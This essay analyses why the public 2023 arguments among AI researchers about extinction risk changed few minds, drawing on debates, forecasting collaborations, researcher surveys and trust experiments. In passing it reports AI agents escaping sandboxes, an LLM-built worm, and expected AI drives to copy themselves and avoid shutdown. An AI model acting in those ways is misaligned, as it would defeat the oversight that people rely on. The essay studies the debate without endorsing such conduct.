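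Scientists sometimes change their minds in adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of participants. About 34 percent reported that they or their opponent had updated their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated. They rarely abandoned their original theory, but some learned when their own idea held and when their opponent's did. Their studies at least produced new results to respond to, which an argument on X does not.

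### The Munk Debate

Researchers have also argued about AI extinction risk in longer formats. Each removes some of the suspected causes, so these arguments offer a rough test of whether X's format was to blame.

| Format | Very short posts | Audience to impress | Ranking | Public positions to defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments on X | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Munk Debate, June 2023 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
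| Recorded talk between Hinton and Ng, June 2023 | No | To some extent | No | Yes |
| Adversarial collaboration, April and May 2023 | No | No | No | Very little |

The Munk Debate gave the speakers more time but was still a contest. On 22 June 2023, in Toronto, Bengio and Tegmark defended the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed it. Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement, followed by rebuttals, about forty minutes of open discussion, and closing statements.

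Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3-point swing to LeCun and Mitchell, which would leave 64 percent in favour.

Munk Debates (2023) also promoted an article about the event by claiming that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. A 3-point swing does not show this, because opposite changes cancel out. If 10 percent had moved from supporting the motion to opposing it and 7 percent had moved the other way, the swing would have been 3 points, but 17 percent would have changed their minds.

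The swing could even have appeared without anyone changing their mind, because people could ignore the email. If half of the motion's opponents had answered it but only 44 percent of its supporters had, measured support would have fallen from 67 to 64 percent. The vote is therefore poor evidence of who argued better or whether the debate changed anyone's mind.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who shared Bengio's concern, listed five ways in which he thought the two sides had talked past each other:

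1. LeCun said there was no existential threat because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise the threat so that they would solve it.
2. The speakers drifted into discussing when dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it, although the motion mentioned neither.
3. Both sides chose arguments partly for the mood they created.
4. They moved between the size of the danger and what governments should do about it, without noticing the difference.
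5. Mitchell argued that talking about extinction distracted people from present harms such as misinformation and bias.

Byrnes compared the disagreement about solving the problem to two views of fire in a city. A resident can reasonably think that a fire will not destroy the whole city, because it has fire codes and a fire department. The fire chief has to take that possibility extremely seriously, because it is unlikely only as long as the department does its job. So LeCun and Bengio could have agreed about the final probability and still voted differently on the motion.

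On timing, Byrnes pointed out that if astronomers predicted a giant meteor would hit the Earth in 2123, everyone would call it an existential threat. Mitchell's point about distraction depends on whether the motion is true. Talking about extinction may waste attention if the chance of it is very small, but a 10 percent chance deserves a great deal of attention.

Several of these confusions also appeared on X, for instance when LeCun's list of doomer beliefs moved from the danger of AI to a monopoly over it. The debaters in Toronto had more time but still fell into them. They were two teams trying to win over an audience and had little reason to stop and separate the questions.

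The team format also hid a disagreement between LeCun and his partner, Mitchell. According to Byrnes, LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years through designs other than language models, which was close to what their opponents, Bengio and Tegmark, expected. Mitchell thought that AI capable of threatening humanity would not arrive in the foreseeable future, and that LeCun's research programme would fail. As her teammate, LeCun had no reason to argue with her on stage.

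Byrnes thought most of his own disagreement with LeCun stemmed from one point. LeCun believed he knew roughly how to build an obedient human-level AI, but Byrnes thought the same design would produce a system that pursued its own interests with no regard for people. If LeCun could be persuaded of this, Byrnes expected him to give up many of his other arguments, including the idea that good AIs would stop bad ones.

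Written discussion also lets people correct misunderstandings that would go uncorrected in a debate hall. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a LessWrong post, originally gave Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 percent. Bengio replied in the comments that the figure was an estimate for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

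### Hinton and Ng in conversation

Hinton and Ng's recorded conversation that month had no vote and no teams. Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* quotes Hinton as saying that when researchers disagree, others can more easily "cherry-pick opinions that suit their agendas". He thought the field had split into factions, and that researchers should at least agree on some of the main threats, because governments would ask for their technical opinions.

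Ng and Hinton thought it would help if researchers first settled whether language models understand what they say. Ng later wrote in *The Batch* (*Medical AI Advances, Chatbots Work the Drive-Thru, ChatGPT Racks Up Server Fees*) that he and Hinton agreed that the models understand the world. They did not agree on whether AI might cause extinction.

The conversation ruled out one possible reason for the disagreement. If Ng had doubted the danger because he thought the models understood nothing, agreeing with Hinton that they understood something should have made him more worried. But in October he was still calling warnings of extinction "sensationalist", according to The Batch.

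Hinton and Ng shared a stage again at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, with Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher who created the ImageNet image database. Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, reports that Hinton cited AIs that had escaped their sandboxes and a computer worm that University of Toronto researchers had built with language models. An ordinary worm looks for the same security flaw everywhere, but this one finds new flaws as it spreads. Ng acknowledged the security risks but rejected the idea that generative AI was becoming a rival species that could take over the world. He also repeated his charge that AI companies were spreading fear to get laws against open models.

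Ng gave a reason for his confidence that could be a more useful point to debate than whether AI understands. He said people have accumulated a huge amount of context from their conversations, experience and work, and he saw no plausible way for AI to close this gap "for many decades". Hinton told the BBC a month later that the danger might be ten years away or less. They therefore disagreed partly about timing, and both men could make precise forecasts and check them as the years pass. Neither seems to have proposed doing so, even though they were friends and had plenty of time to talk.

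### Eight weeks of structured argument

While LeCun and Yudkowsky were arguing on Twitter in April 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute was running a project with almost the opposite format. It brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

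Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

The project lasted eight weeks, during which the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on an online forum set up for the project, and moderators stepped in when an exchange became combative. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. The published report uses aliases, so participants could change their minds without being publicly named.

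Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is narrower than the usual definition because it excludes an AI takeover in which most people survive.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
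| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and 167 times at the end. The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously. One lowered their estimate from 60 to 30 percent, partly because of "a public statement by most of the leading figures", presumably the extinction statement of 30 May. The public campaign may have reassured some worried experts more than eight weeks of talking to sceptics did.

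The sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* seemed to understand each other. In a survey at the end, each could summarise the other's best arguments much as the people who held them did. However, a reader who commented on the report noticed that the sceptics' summary left out one reply. The sceptics' main argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and a concerned participant had replied that many things would have to go right for it to survive.

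Spelling out more premises might not have helped either. The concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, but the sceptics generally distrusted them as a way to predict the future, and may have seen each premise as another place where the argument could fail.

The project was better at finding cruxes than at changing minds. Participants and moderators suggested about 250 questions that would be settled by 2030, made quick forecasts on 33 and examined four in more depth. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned group would become less worried if this did not happen, and the sceptics would become more worried if it did.

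But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 percent on average, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The reduction is small for a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can therefore give at most a 10 percent chance that her estimate will be 1 percent by 2030, because a 10 percent chance of 1 percent already contributes 0.1 percent to the average. She cannot expect the answer to any crux to change her estimate much, though it still might.

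The discussions also showed that the groups disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about what would follow. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30 percent chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, not far below the concerned group's 40 percent.

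The two groups may also have been closer on policy than their estimates suggest. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25 percent chance. Governments could act on views like these without waiting for the groups to agree on a number.

Removing short posts, likes, ranking and public pride did not bring the groups much closer together, so the main causes of the deadlock must be deeper. It is harder to tell how much harm X did, because nobody assigned a similar group to argue there for eight weeks, and none of the six participants in the public dispute is known to have taken part in the project. The organisers also chose people who disagreed strongly, and two months may be too short to change views built up over many years.

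### Disagreements about causes and forecasts

Koçak and colleagues offer an explanation for why talking longer changed so little. They classified the premises in each podcast argument about existential risk, then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones. Language models then identified each pair's "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

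| Type of premise | Example | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Many good AIs would stop a bad one | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | New technologies have always led to countermeasures | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts made up about two fifths of the premises but two thirds of the root disagreements. Value judgements made up a smaller share of the root disagreements than of the premises.

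One of the pairs was LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who co-wrote the catalogue of sceptical arguments. Yampolskiy thinks permanently controlling a superintelligence is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues traced their disagreement to whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AIs could make failures recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

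The argument over extinction contains plenty of confusion, as the Munk Debate showed, but according to the analysis, most of those who seem to disagree about it really do. In 82 percent of the pairs on existential risk, the optimist's and pessimist's conclusions contradicted each other. The figure was only 26 percent for the risks AI poses to human relationships, because many speakers who sounded opposed were making claims that could both be true.

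These figures depend on the judgement of language models. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments the models had extracted and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover how the models had classified the disagreements. The people in each pair may also never have spoken to each other, and might have resolved some of their differences if they had. Still, the result agrees with what Rosenberg and colleagues found by having opponents talk for weeks.

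Evidence could in principle settle disagreements about causes and forecasts, which makes them easier to resolve than a clash of values, but most of that evidence does not exist yet. Nobody can observe whether guardrails hold on a superintelligence before there is one. Longer conversations between LeCun and Hinton in 2023 would not have produced that observation. The missing evidence probably explains more of the deadlock than the design of X does.

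X may have done more damage by shifting the argument to people's motives. In the last week of October 2023, LeCun, Ng and Hinton argued largely about who was lobbying and who was sincere, which would not have settled any of the root disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy. Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes about causes and forecasts can turn into conflicts of identity, which evidence is much less likely to resolve. Accusations of bad faith before a large audience seem likely to cause this, though their study did not test it.

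A moderator could not have supplied the missing evidence either, but could have asked LeCun and Hinton what they would conclude if it arrived. Participants in the adversarial collaboration had to estimate the chance of catastrophe if a particular event happened by 2030. If the two men had written down such estimates in 2023 for AI agents breaking out of their sandboxes, people could have compared them with what they said when that happened three years later.

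## How other researchers received the exchanges

LeCun, Hinton and the others argued in front of thousands of researchers in their field. Some people replied to or liked their posts, and a few commentators wrote about the exchanges in newsletters and on forums. Most researchers said nothing in public. No published study seems to have measured whether the exchanges changed anyone's view of extinction risk.

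To find out whether an exchange changed researchers' views, someone would have had to ask them about the risk before and after it, then compare those who had read the exchange with those who had not. October 2023 was a good opportunity, because Grace and colleagues had finished their large survey just before Tegmark and LeCun started arguing on X. Asking some of the respondents the same questions again in November would have given at least a rough answer.

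Two studies come fairly close. One, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a science book talk at Harvard in March 2026, asking people before and after the talk how large they thought the risk was, how confident they were, and how much priority it deserved. But these people had come to hear a structured presentation, which is very different from coming across a quarrel on X.

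The other study, *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024), maps three months of posts from a dispute between Musk and OpenAI's team. It covers the wording of the posts, not readers' opinions of them. Software that rates text as positive or negative missed a change in the discussion that the researchers could see, so they also coded the posts by keyword. Such software might also miss changes in the replies to Hinton and LeCun.

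### Likes and replies

A public archive has a run of 100 posts by LeCun from late November and December 2023, and it records the number of likes for 90 of them. The median for those 90 was about 460 likes.

| LeCun's post | Likes |
|---|---|
| A numbered list of claims, including that superhuman AI will exist, stay under human control and not kill people | 6,300 |
| President Macron has made him a knight of the Legion of Honour | 5,500 |
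| Human-level AI is "always 10-20 years away" | 1,400 |
| AI doomers are the "useful idiots" of the proprietary AI industry | 937 |
| A repost of his answer to Hinton about whether language models understand | 649 |
| AI systems are "white boxes that we design" | 445 |
| A repost of a joke telling "AI alarmists" to stop "HALlucinating" | 291 |

The numbered list was the most popular of the 90 posts, with nearly seven times as many likes as the insult about useful idiots, so many people evidently liked hearing that AI would not kill them. The evidence that audiences reward hostility is mixed. The insult got more likes than the technical answer to Hinton, but the joke about alarmists did worse than a typical post.

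These posts are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. LeCun introduced the list as a summary of a "short and juicy tirade", so some people may have liked the tirade rather than the claims. Ten of the posts have no recorded count, including the one in which he argued that Einstein's intelligence did not make him powerful. The archive contains no posts by Hinton, Bengio or Tegmark, so it can't show which side was more popular.

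Even a complete set of like counts would not show how many readers agreed. Suppose 700,000 people saw the numbered list. It would get 6,300 likes if 30 percent of them agreed with it and 3 percent of those liked it, or if 60 percent agreed and 1.5 percent of those liked it. X shows no count of dislikes, and people who follow LeCun are more likely than others to see his posts and to agree with them. The total also combines likes from machine learning professors with likes from people who enjoy arguments.

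Nobody seems to have counted the replies by content or author. Marcus had the impression that "a lot of people pounded on Hinton" during the November 2023 round. He also described a contribution from Nando de Freitas, a researcher at Google DeepMind, as "rather soberly" worded. His impression of the replies is weak evidence, because X shows different users different replies and angry readers are probably more likely to reply than readers who are still thinking.

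### Bad faith or too little charity

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, published a transcript of LeCun and Yudkowsky's April 2023 argument because he had not seen anyone else preserve it. He concluded that LeCun was "acting in bad faith and failing to make valid arguments" and called the comparison between AI and corporations "Obvious Nonsense". He said he would not have written about the argument if LeCun had not been Meta's chief AI scientist. He pledged not to cover LeCun again unless his views changed substantially or his actions became far more important.

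The comparison with corporations is weak, but that is poor evidence that LeCun argued in bad faith. On a podcast in 2019, he had already compared designing AI objectives to writing laws, so he probably believed the comparison and had not invented it to escape a difficult argument.

Mowshowitz had also overstated LeCun's position by writing that LeCun saw zero threat from AI. Paul Christiano objected that the linked post didn't say or even imply this, and Mowshowitz edited the line. Mowshowitz then produced a different post, in which LeCun wrote that the worst outcome would be failing to make AI systems safe, in which case "we won't deploy them". Christiano agreed that this suggested an unreasonably low estimate of the risk. Their discussion gave a more accurate account of LeCun's view than the original argument on Twitter had.

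Other commenters were harsher than Mowshowitz. One wrote that LeCun was "functioning as a troll" and had no thought-out position on AI risk. Another looked up several definitions of trolling and decided that LeCun met all of them, even if he believed what he was saying. Others quoted the novelist Upton Sinclair's observation that people struggle to understand something when they are paid not to. One reader guessed that LeCun wrote as if Meta's personnel department read every post. Another replied that an employee who could not speak his mind could keep quiet, and that LeCun seemed to have a personal grudge. LeCun kept saying the same things after he left Meta, which supports this reply.

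A few people asked for more charity toward LeCun. One pointed out that he was "a Turing Award winner, for God's sake", and that he had a rough plan for human-level AI that included a rough plan for safety. He had published the plan in 2022, so this is a good reply to the claim that he had no thought-out position. Another reader defended LeCun's post saying that scientists learn to avoid deluding themselves by doing a PhD and getting their work through peer review. Mowshowitz had taken him to mean that this was the only way to avoid false beliefs, but the reader thought LeCun might just have been describing one way, which he had used himself.

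The commenters also disagreed about whether arguing with LeCun was worthwhile. One suspected that LeCun wasn't trying very hard because he thought he had higher status than Yudkowsky, and predicted that he would put more thought into the debate if a ban on training larger models gained political support. He would then be more likely to see the danger, this commenter thought. Another expected that more effort would only help LeCun find cleverer reasons not to believe in the danger.

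California came close to testing this in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, though the bill was much milder than a ban. LeCun campaigned against it and became no more worried about extinction. This fits the pessimistic prediction better, but it would also be expected if he thought hard about the arguments and still found them unconvincing.

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, the forum where these comments appeared, so its readers were far more likely than most researchers to share his fears. Their comments show how people who already disagreed with LeCun reacted to his posts, but give very little evidence of how the posts affected undecided researchers.

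### Marcus's winner and a friend's conversion

In his newsletter, Marcus described the November 2023 round as four heavyweights "slugging it out on X" and wrote, "There were no winners here." He criticised LeCun's "customary lack of humility" and agreed with Hinton that LeCun was not a good listener. A few paragraphs later he changed his mind and named Tegmark the "one clear overall winner", because in his view nearly everything Tegmark had said about regulation that week was true.

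Marcus's verdict is mostly about European law. Negotiations over the AI Act were nearly over, and he asked readers who knew anyone in a European government to contact that person. He judged that LeCun won the argument over whether language models understand and that Tegmark won the one over regulation, in each case because the winner's view resembled his own. He had recently rejected Tegmark's research on language models, so he wasn't just siding with a friend. But a reader who wanted less regulation could have judged LeCun the winner of the same exchange.

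Two of his readers drew conclusions about experts in general. One thought that 1,000 physicists polled in 1950 would all have called nuclear weapons an existential threat, while ten leading AI researchers would give at least four different opinions about AI. Given that disagreement, this reader found it hard to blame the US Congress for regulating too much or too little. The other joked that nobody needed AI to doom humanity with "jokers like this lot pulling the strings". If many people reacted like this, the exchanges may have reduced respect for both sides without persuading anyone of either position.

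*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* contains the clearest report of someone changing their mind. Hinton's warnings persuaded a friend of the author in May 2023. The author thought the friend had moved too far on the word of one expert, but found this understandable. The essay also argues that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun knew less about the newest models than the people building them, since only one big paper from the previous five years had any of the three as an author.

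This is a second-hand story about one person, and Hinton's standing, rather than an argument on X, seems to have persuaded him. Hinton's main exchanges with LeCun and Ng were still months away. According to the essay, such announcements also meant that sceptics could no longer say that hardly any modern machine learning experts took the danger seriously. Hinton and Bengio could achieve this just by stating their views, without winning any argument against LeCun.

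### Researchers who kept quiet

Surveys are the best evidence about researchers who said nothing in public, though the large ones mostly measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field instead asked researchers which arguments they accepted. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the same fellowship programme as Field.

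Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
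| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
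| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Respondents agreed with some of LeCun's premises more than others. Only 27 percent thought existing methods could produce AGI, so his view that human-level AI needs a new design was closer to the typical respondent's than Hinton's was. But about half expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge by themselves, whereas LeCun thought an AI would have them only if people put them there. Just over a third agreed that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI.

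The 77 percent figure is weak evidence of support for Hinton and Bengio because the statement is easy to accept. Even LeCun wanted engineers to build guardrails. Someone can think that researchers should be concerned about a danger and also that Yudkowsky exaggerates it. Since 43 percent also said that catastrophic risks were overstated, at least 20 percent of the respondents must have agreed with both statements if all of them answered both.

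Field found that respondents who thought the risks overstated also tended to think that AIs would have no goals of their own and that people could switch them off. He called this seeing AI as a "controllable tool". Other respondents expected AIs to develop drives of their own and thought researchers should be concerned, which he called seeing AI as an "uncontrollable agent". These clusters resemble LeCun's and Hinton's positions, but the answers within each may be only weakly related. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Many researchers must therefore have held a mixture of the two views.

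The survey's abstract understates how many researchers had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. The abstract gives the figure as 21 percent, but in the results that is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. About 16 percent more knew a little, so at least 37 percent had heard of it. The true share was probably higher, because the remaining 63 percent includes people who had only heard of the term as well as those who never had.

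Respondents could also know the idea without knowing the term. About half expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, more than the share who knew even a little about instrumental convergence. Many of them may have met the idea in a film or an argument on X, or worked it out for themselves. And 43 percent of respondents were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in machine learning theory, so not knowing a term doesn't always mean that someone is incompetent to judge the subject.

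Field also tested whether reading an argument would change researchers' minds. He randomly assigned each person one of four short passages:

- an essay by Russell on the danger of AI with the wrong goals
- Bill Joy's warning about several new technologies, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"
- a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as a comparison

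Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The dramatic forecast had about the same effect as the *Wired* article. They found Russell's essay the most convincing.

Field suggested that people may be defensive and find it hard to update their beliefs. But only 87 respondents reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage. With groups that small, a simple comparison of two passages would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Few people would move that far after reading for less than five minutes. The result rules out a dramatic effect, but Field could have missed a shift of a quarter of a point.

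The survey didn't ask about social media, so nobody knows how many respondents had read the 2023 exchanges. They must have answered after those exchanges, because Aschenbrenner published his forecast in June 2024. Field wrote that the online debate had begun to turn "tribal", with people calling one another names such as "doomer". Asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the assumption that people who warn of it are talking exclusively about large language models, which suggests that some of the confusion in the public dispute had spread.

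### What persuades machine learning researchers

Long private conversations may influence researchers more than short passages do. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to leading conferences, about the risks of advanced AI. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they would have an incentive to avoid being switched off. The researchers were split on both.

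Researchers interviewed more than a year before LeCun argued with Yudkowsky raised objections much like LeCun's. Some said that designers would choose an objective that did not cause the problem, and others that people would test the systems and add safeguards before releasing them. Several also expected people or other AIs to oversee the systems. LeCun's Twitter posts may have been popular partly because they expressed what many researchers already thought.

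Five or six months later, 51 percent of the participants said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. Of the 58 people Gates asked, 24 said they had changed their mind about something during the conversation. These figures probably exaggerate the effect. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, participants may have wanted to be polite, and a lasting effect on someone's beliefs need not mean that they became more worried. Even allowing for this, the results are better than anything on record for an exchange on X. Gates talked to researchers one at a time, without an audience, and answered their objections.

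For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and a colleague, Collin Burns, also asked 28 researchers who had published conference papers to assess eight introductions to AI safety. The participants preferred technical material by machine learning researchers. Their favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, about how AI systems change as they grow. Their least favourite was a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that made the case for existential risk directly. Participants commonly complained that the material was too philosophical or speculative, appealed to fear, or lacked empirical evidence.

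The ranking is only a rough guide, because everyone received the material in the same suggested order and the differences near the top were small. Steinhardt's posts scored 5.7 out of 7 for how much people liked them, and a recorded talk by Gates scored 5.4. A reader calculated that a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 29 percent of the time. Researchers could also like a text without being persuaded by it. Another reader noticed that the popular texts were mostly less insistent about existential risk, so researchers may have liked them because agreeing with them required less of a change of mind.

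Researchers wanted to hear from people in their own field, which gave Hinton and Bengio an advantage over Yudkowsky and philosophers like Carlsmith. But posts about who was lobbying, or about open-sourcing nuclear weapons, contained little of the technical detail and evidence that the participants asked for.

### Trusting experts who insult each other

Psychologists have tested how hostility affects trust in scientists, though mostly by asking laypeople about scientists they don't know. For *Hot topics in science communication*, König and Jucks (2019) ran an online experiment in which participants watched a scientific debate where one speaker was either neutral or aggressive. In similar work on health debates, they had the aggressive speaker complain of "really dumb methodological mistakes" instead of "methodological mistakes". Participants trusted the aggressive speaker less, found his information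 less credible, and felt they had learned less from the debate.

König and Jucks also introduced the speaker to some participants as a scientist and to others as a lobbyist. They trusted the lobbyist less as a person but found his information just as credible. LeCun and Ng's accusations of lobbying could therefore have damaged the reputations of AI executives without making their warnings less credible. However, the participants learned the speaker's job from a neutral introduction, whereas readers of X heard the accusations from the executives' opponents.

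Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues, in *Keep Calm in Heated Debates* (2021), cite two studies in which questioning a researcher's motives hurt the researcher's credibility as much as criticising the evidence did. This is a reason for concern about the exchanges of October 2023, since questioning someone's motives takes far fewer words than properly criticising their evidence.

In one experiment, 222 trainee teachers in Germany read a newspaper article about two experts who disagreed over a vocabulary program. When the experts were rude to each other, readers thought both were less competent, less honest and less well-meaning. But the rudeness did not change how useful readers thought the research would be in the classroom. If the same is true of the AI arguments, LeCun and Hinton would both have lost some trust by attacking each other, but the attacks would not have changed readers' opinions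 about the danger.

Even a polite argument between Hinton and LeCun might have made some people trust AI research less. In *Scientists behaving badly*, Van Witsen describes an experiment by Sedona Chinn and Sol Hart, who showed 1,995 Americans different versions of news stories about research. In one version most scientists agreed with the findings, in another they disagreed politely, and in a third a critic called the work a "garbage study" by "idiot authors". Readers trusted the scientists most when they agreed and least when the critic was insulting, but their trust in science as a whole fell by the same amount whether the disagreement was polite or rude.

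The experiments most similar to an argument on X found that insults hardly affected persuasion. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,226 Americans. Participants read an invented social media discussion in which one person spread misinformation about a vaccine or genetically modified food and, in most versions, another person corrected it. Some versions contained swear words, insults and words in capital letters.

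People consistently rated hostile messages as less competent than neutral ones, but the hostile messages were nearly as persuasive. In one of the larger experiments, attitudes to the vaccine were 7.0 points higher on a 100-point scale after a neutral correction than after no correction, and 5.5 points higher after a hostile one. The difference between the two corrections could easily have been chance. Schmid and Werner concluded that it is better to answer misinformation rudely than not at all.

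LeCun thought he was correcting misinformation, so he might take this as support for his style, but Hinton could also say he was correcting misinformation. In the experiments, only one person had the scientific evidence on their side. AI researchers disagree about extinction risk, so no experimenter could say which of the two men was correcting the other. Each man could also have persuaded some readers, leaving the average opinion unchanged.

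In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) reported another set of experiments, on how a critic's background affects trust in the scientist being criticised. They showed short news articles to three groups of about 105 to 110 people each: Australian students, online participants and members of the public. Each article contained a scientist's claim and a sentence in which somebody else disputed it. All three groups trusted the scientist more if the critic worked outside the relevant field. LeCun and Hinton could not dismiss each other as outsiders, because they had spent their careers on the same subject, but Yudkowsky and Tegmark were more vulnerable to being dismissed this way.

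A critic's vested interest, such as a job at a company that stood to lose money, influenced the students but had little effect on the other two groups. If X users resemble those two groups, LeCun's job at Meta probably made them discount his criticisms of Hinton less than the LessWrong commenters who quoted Upton Sinclair thought they should.
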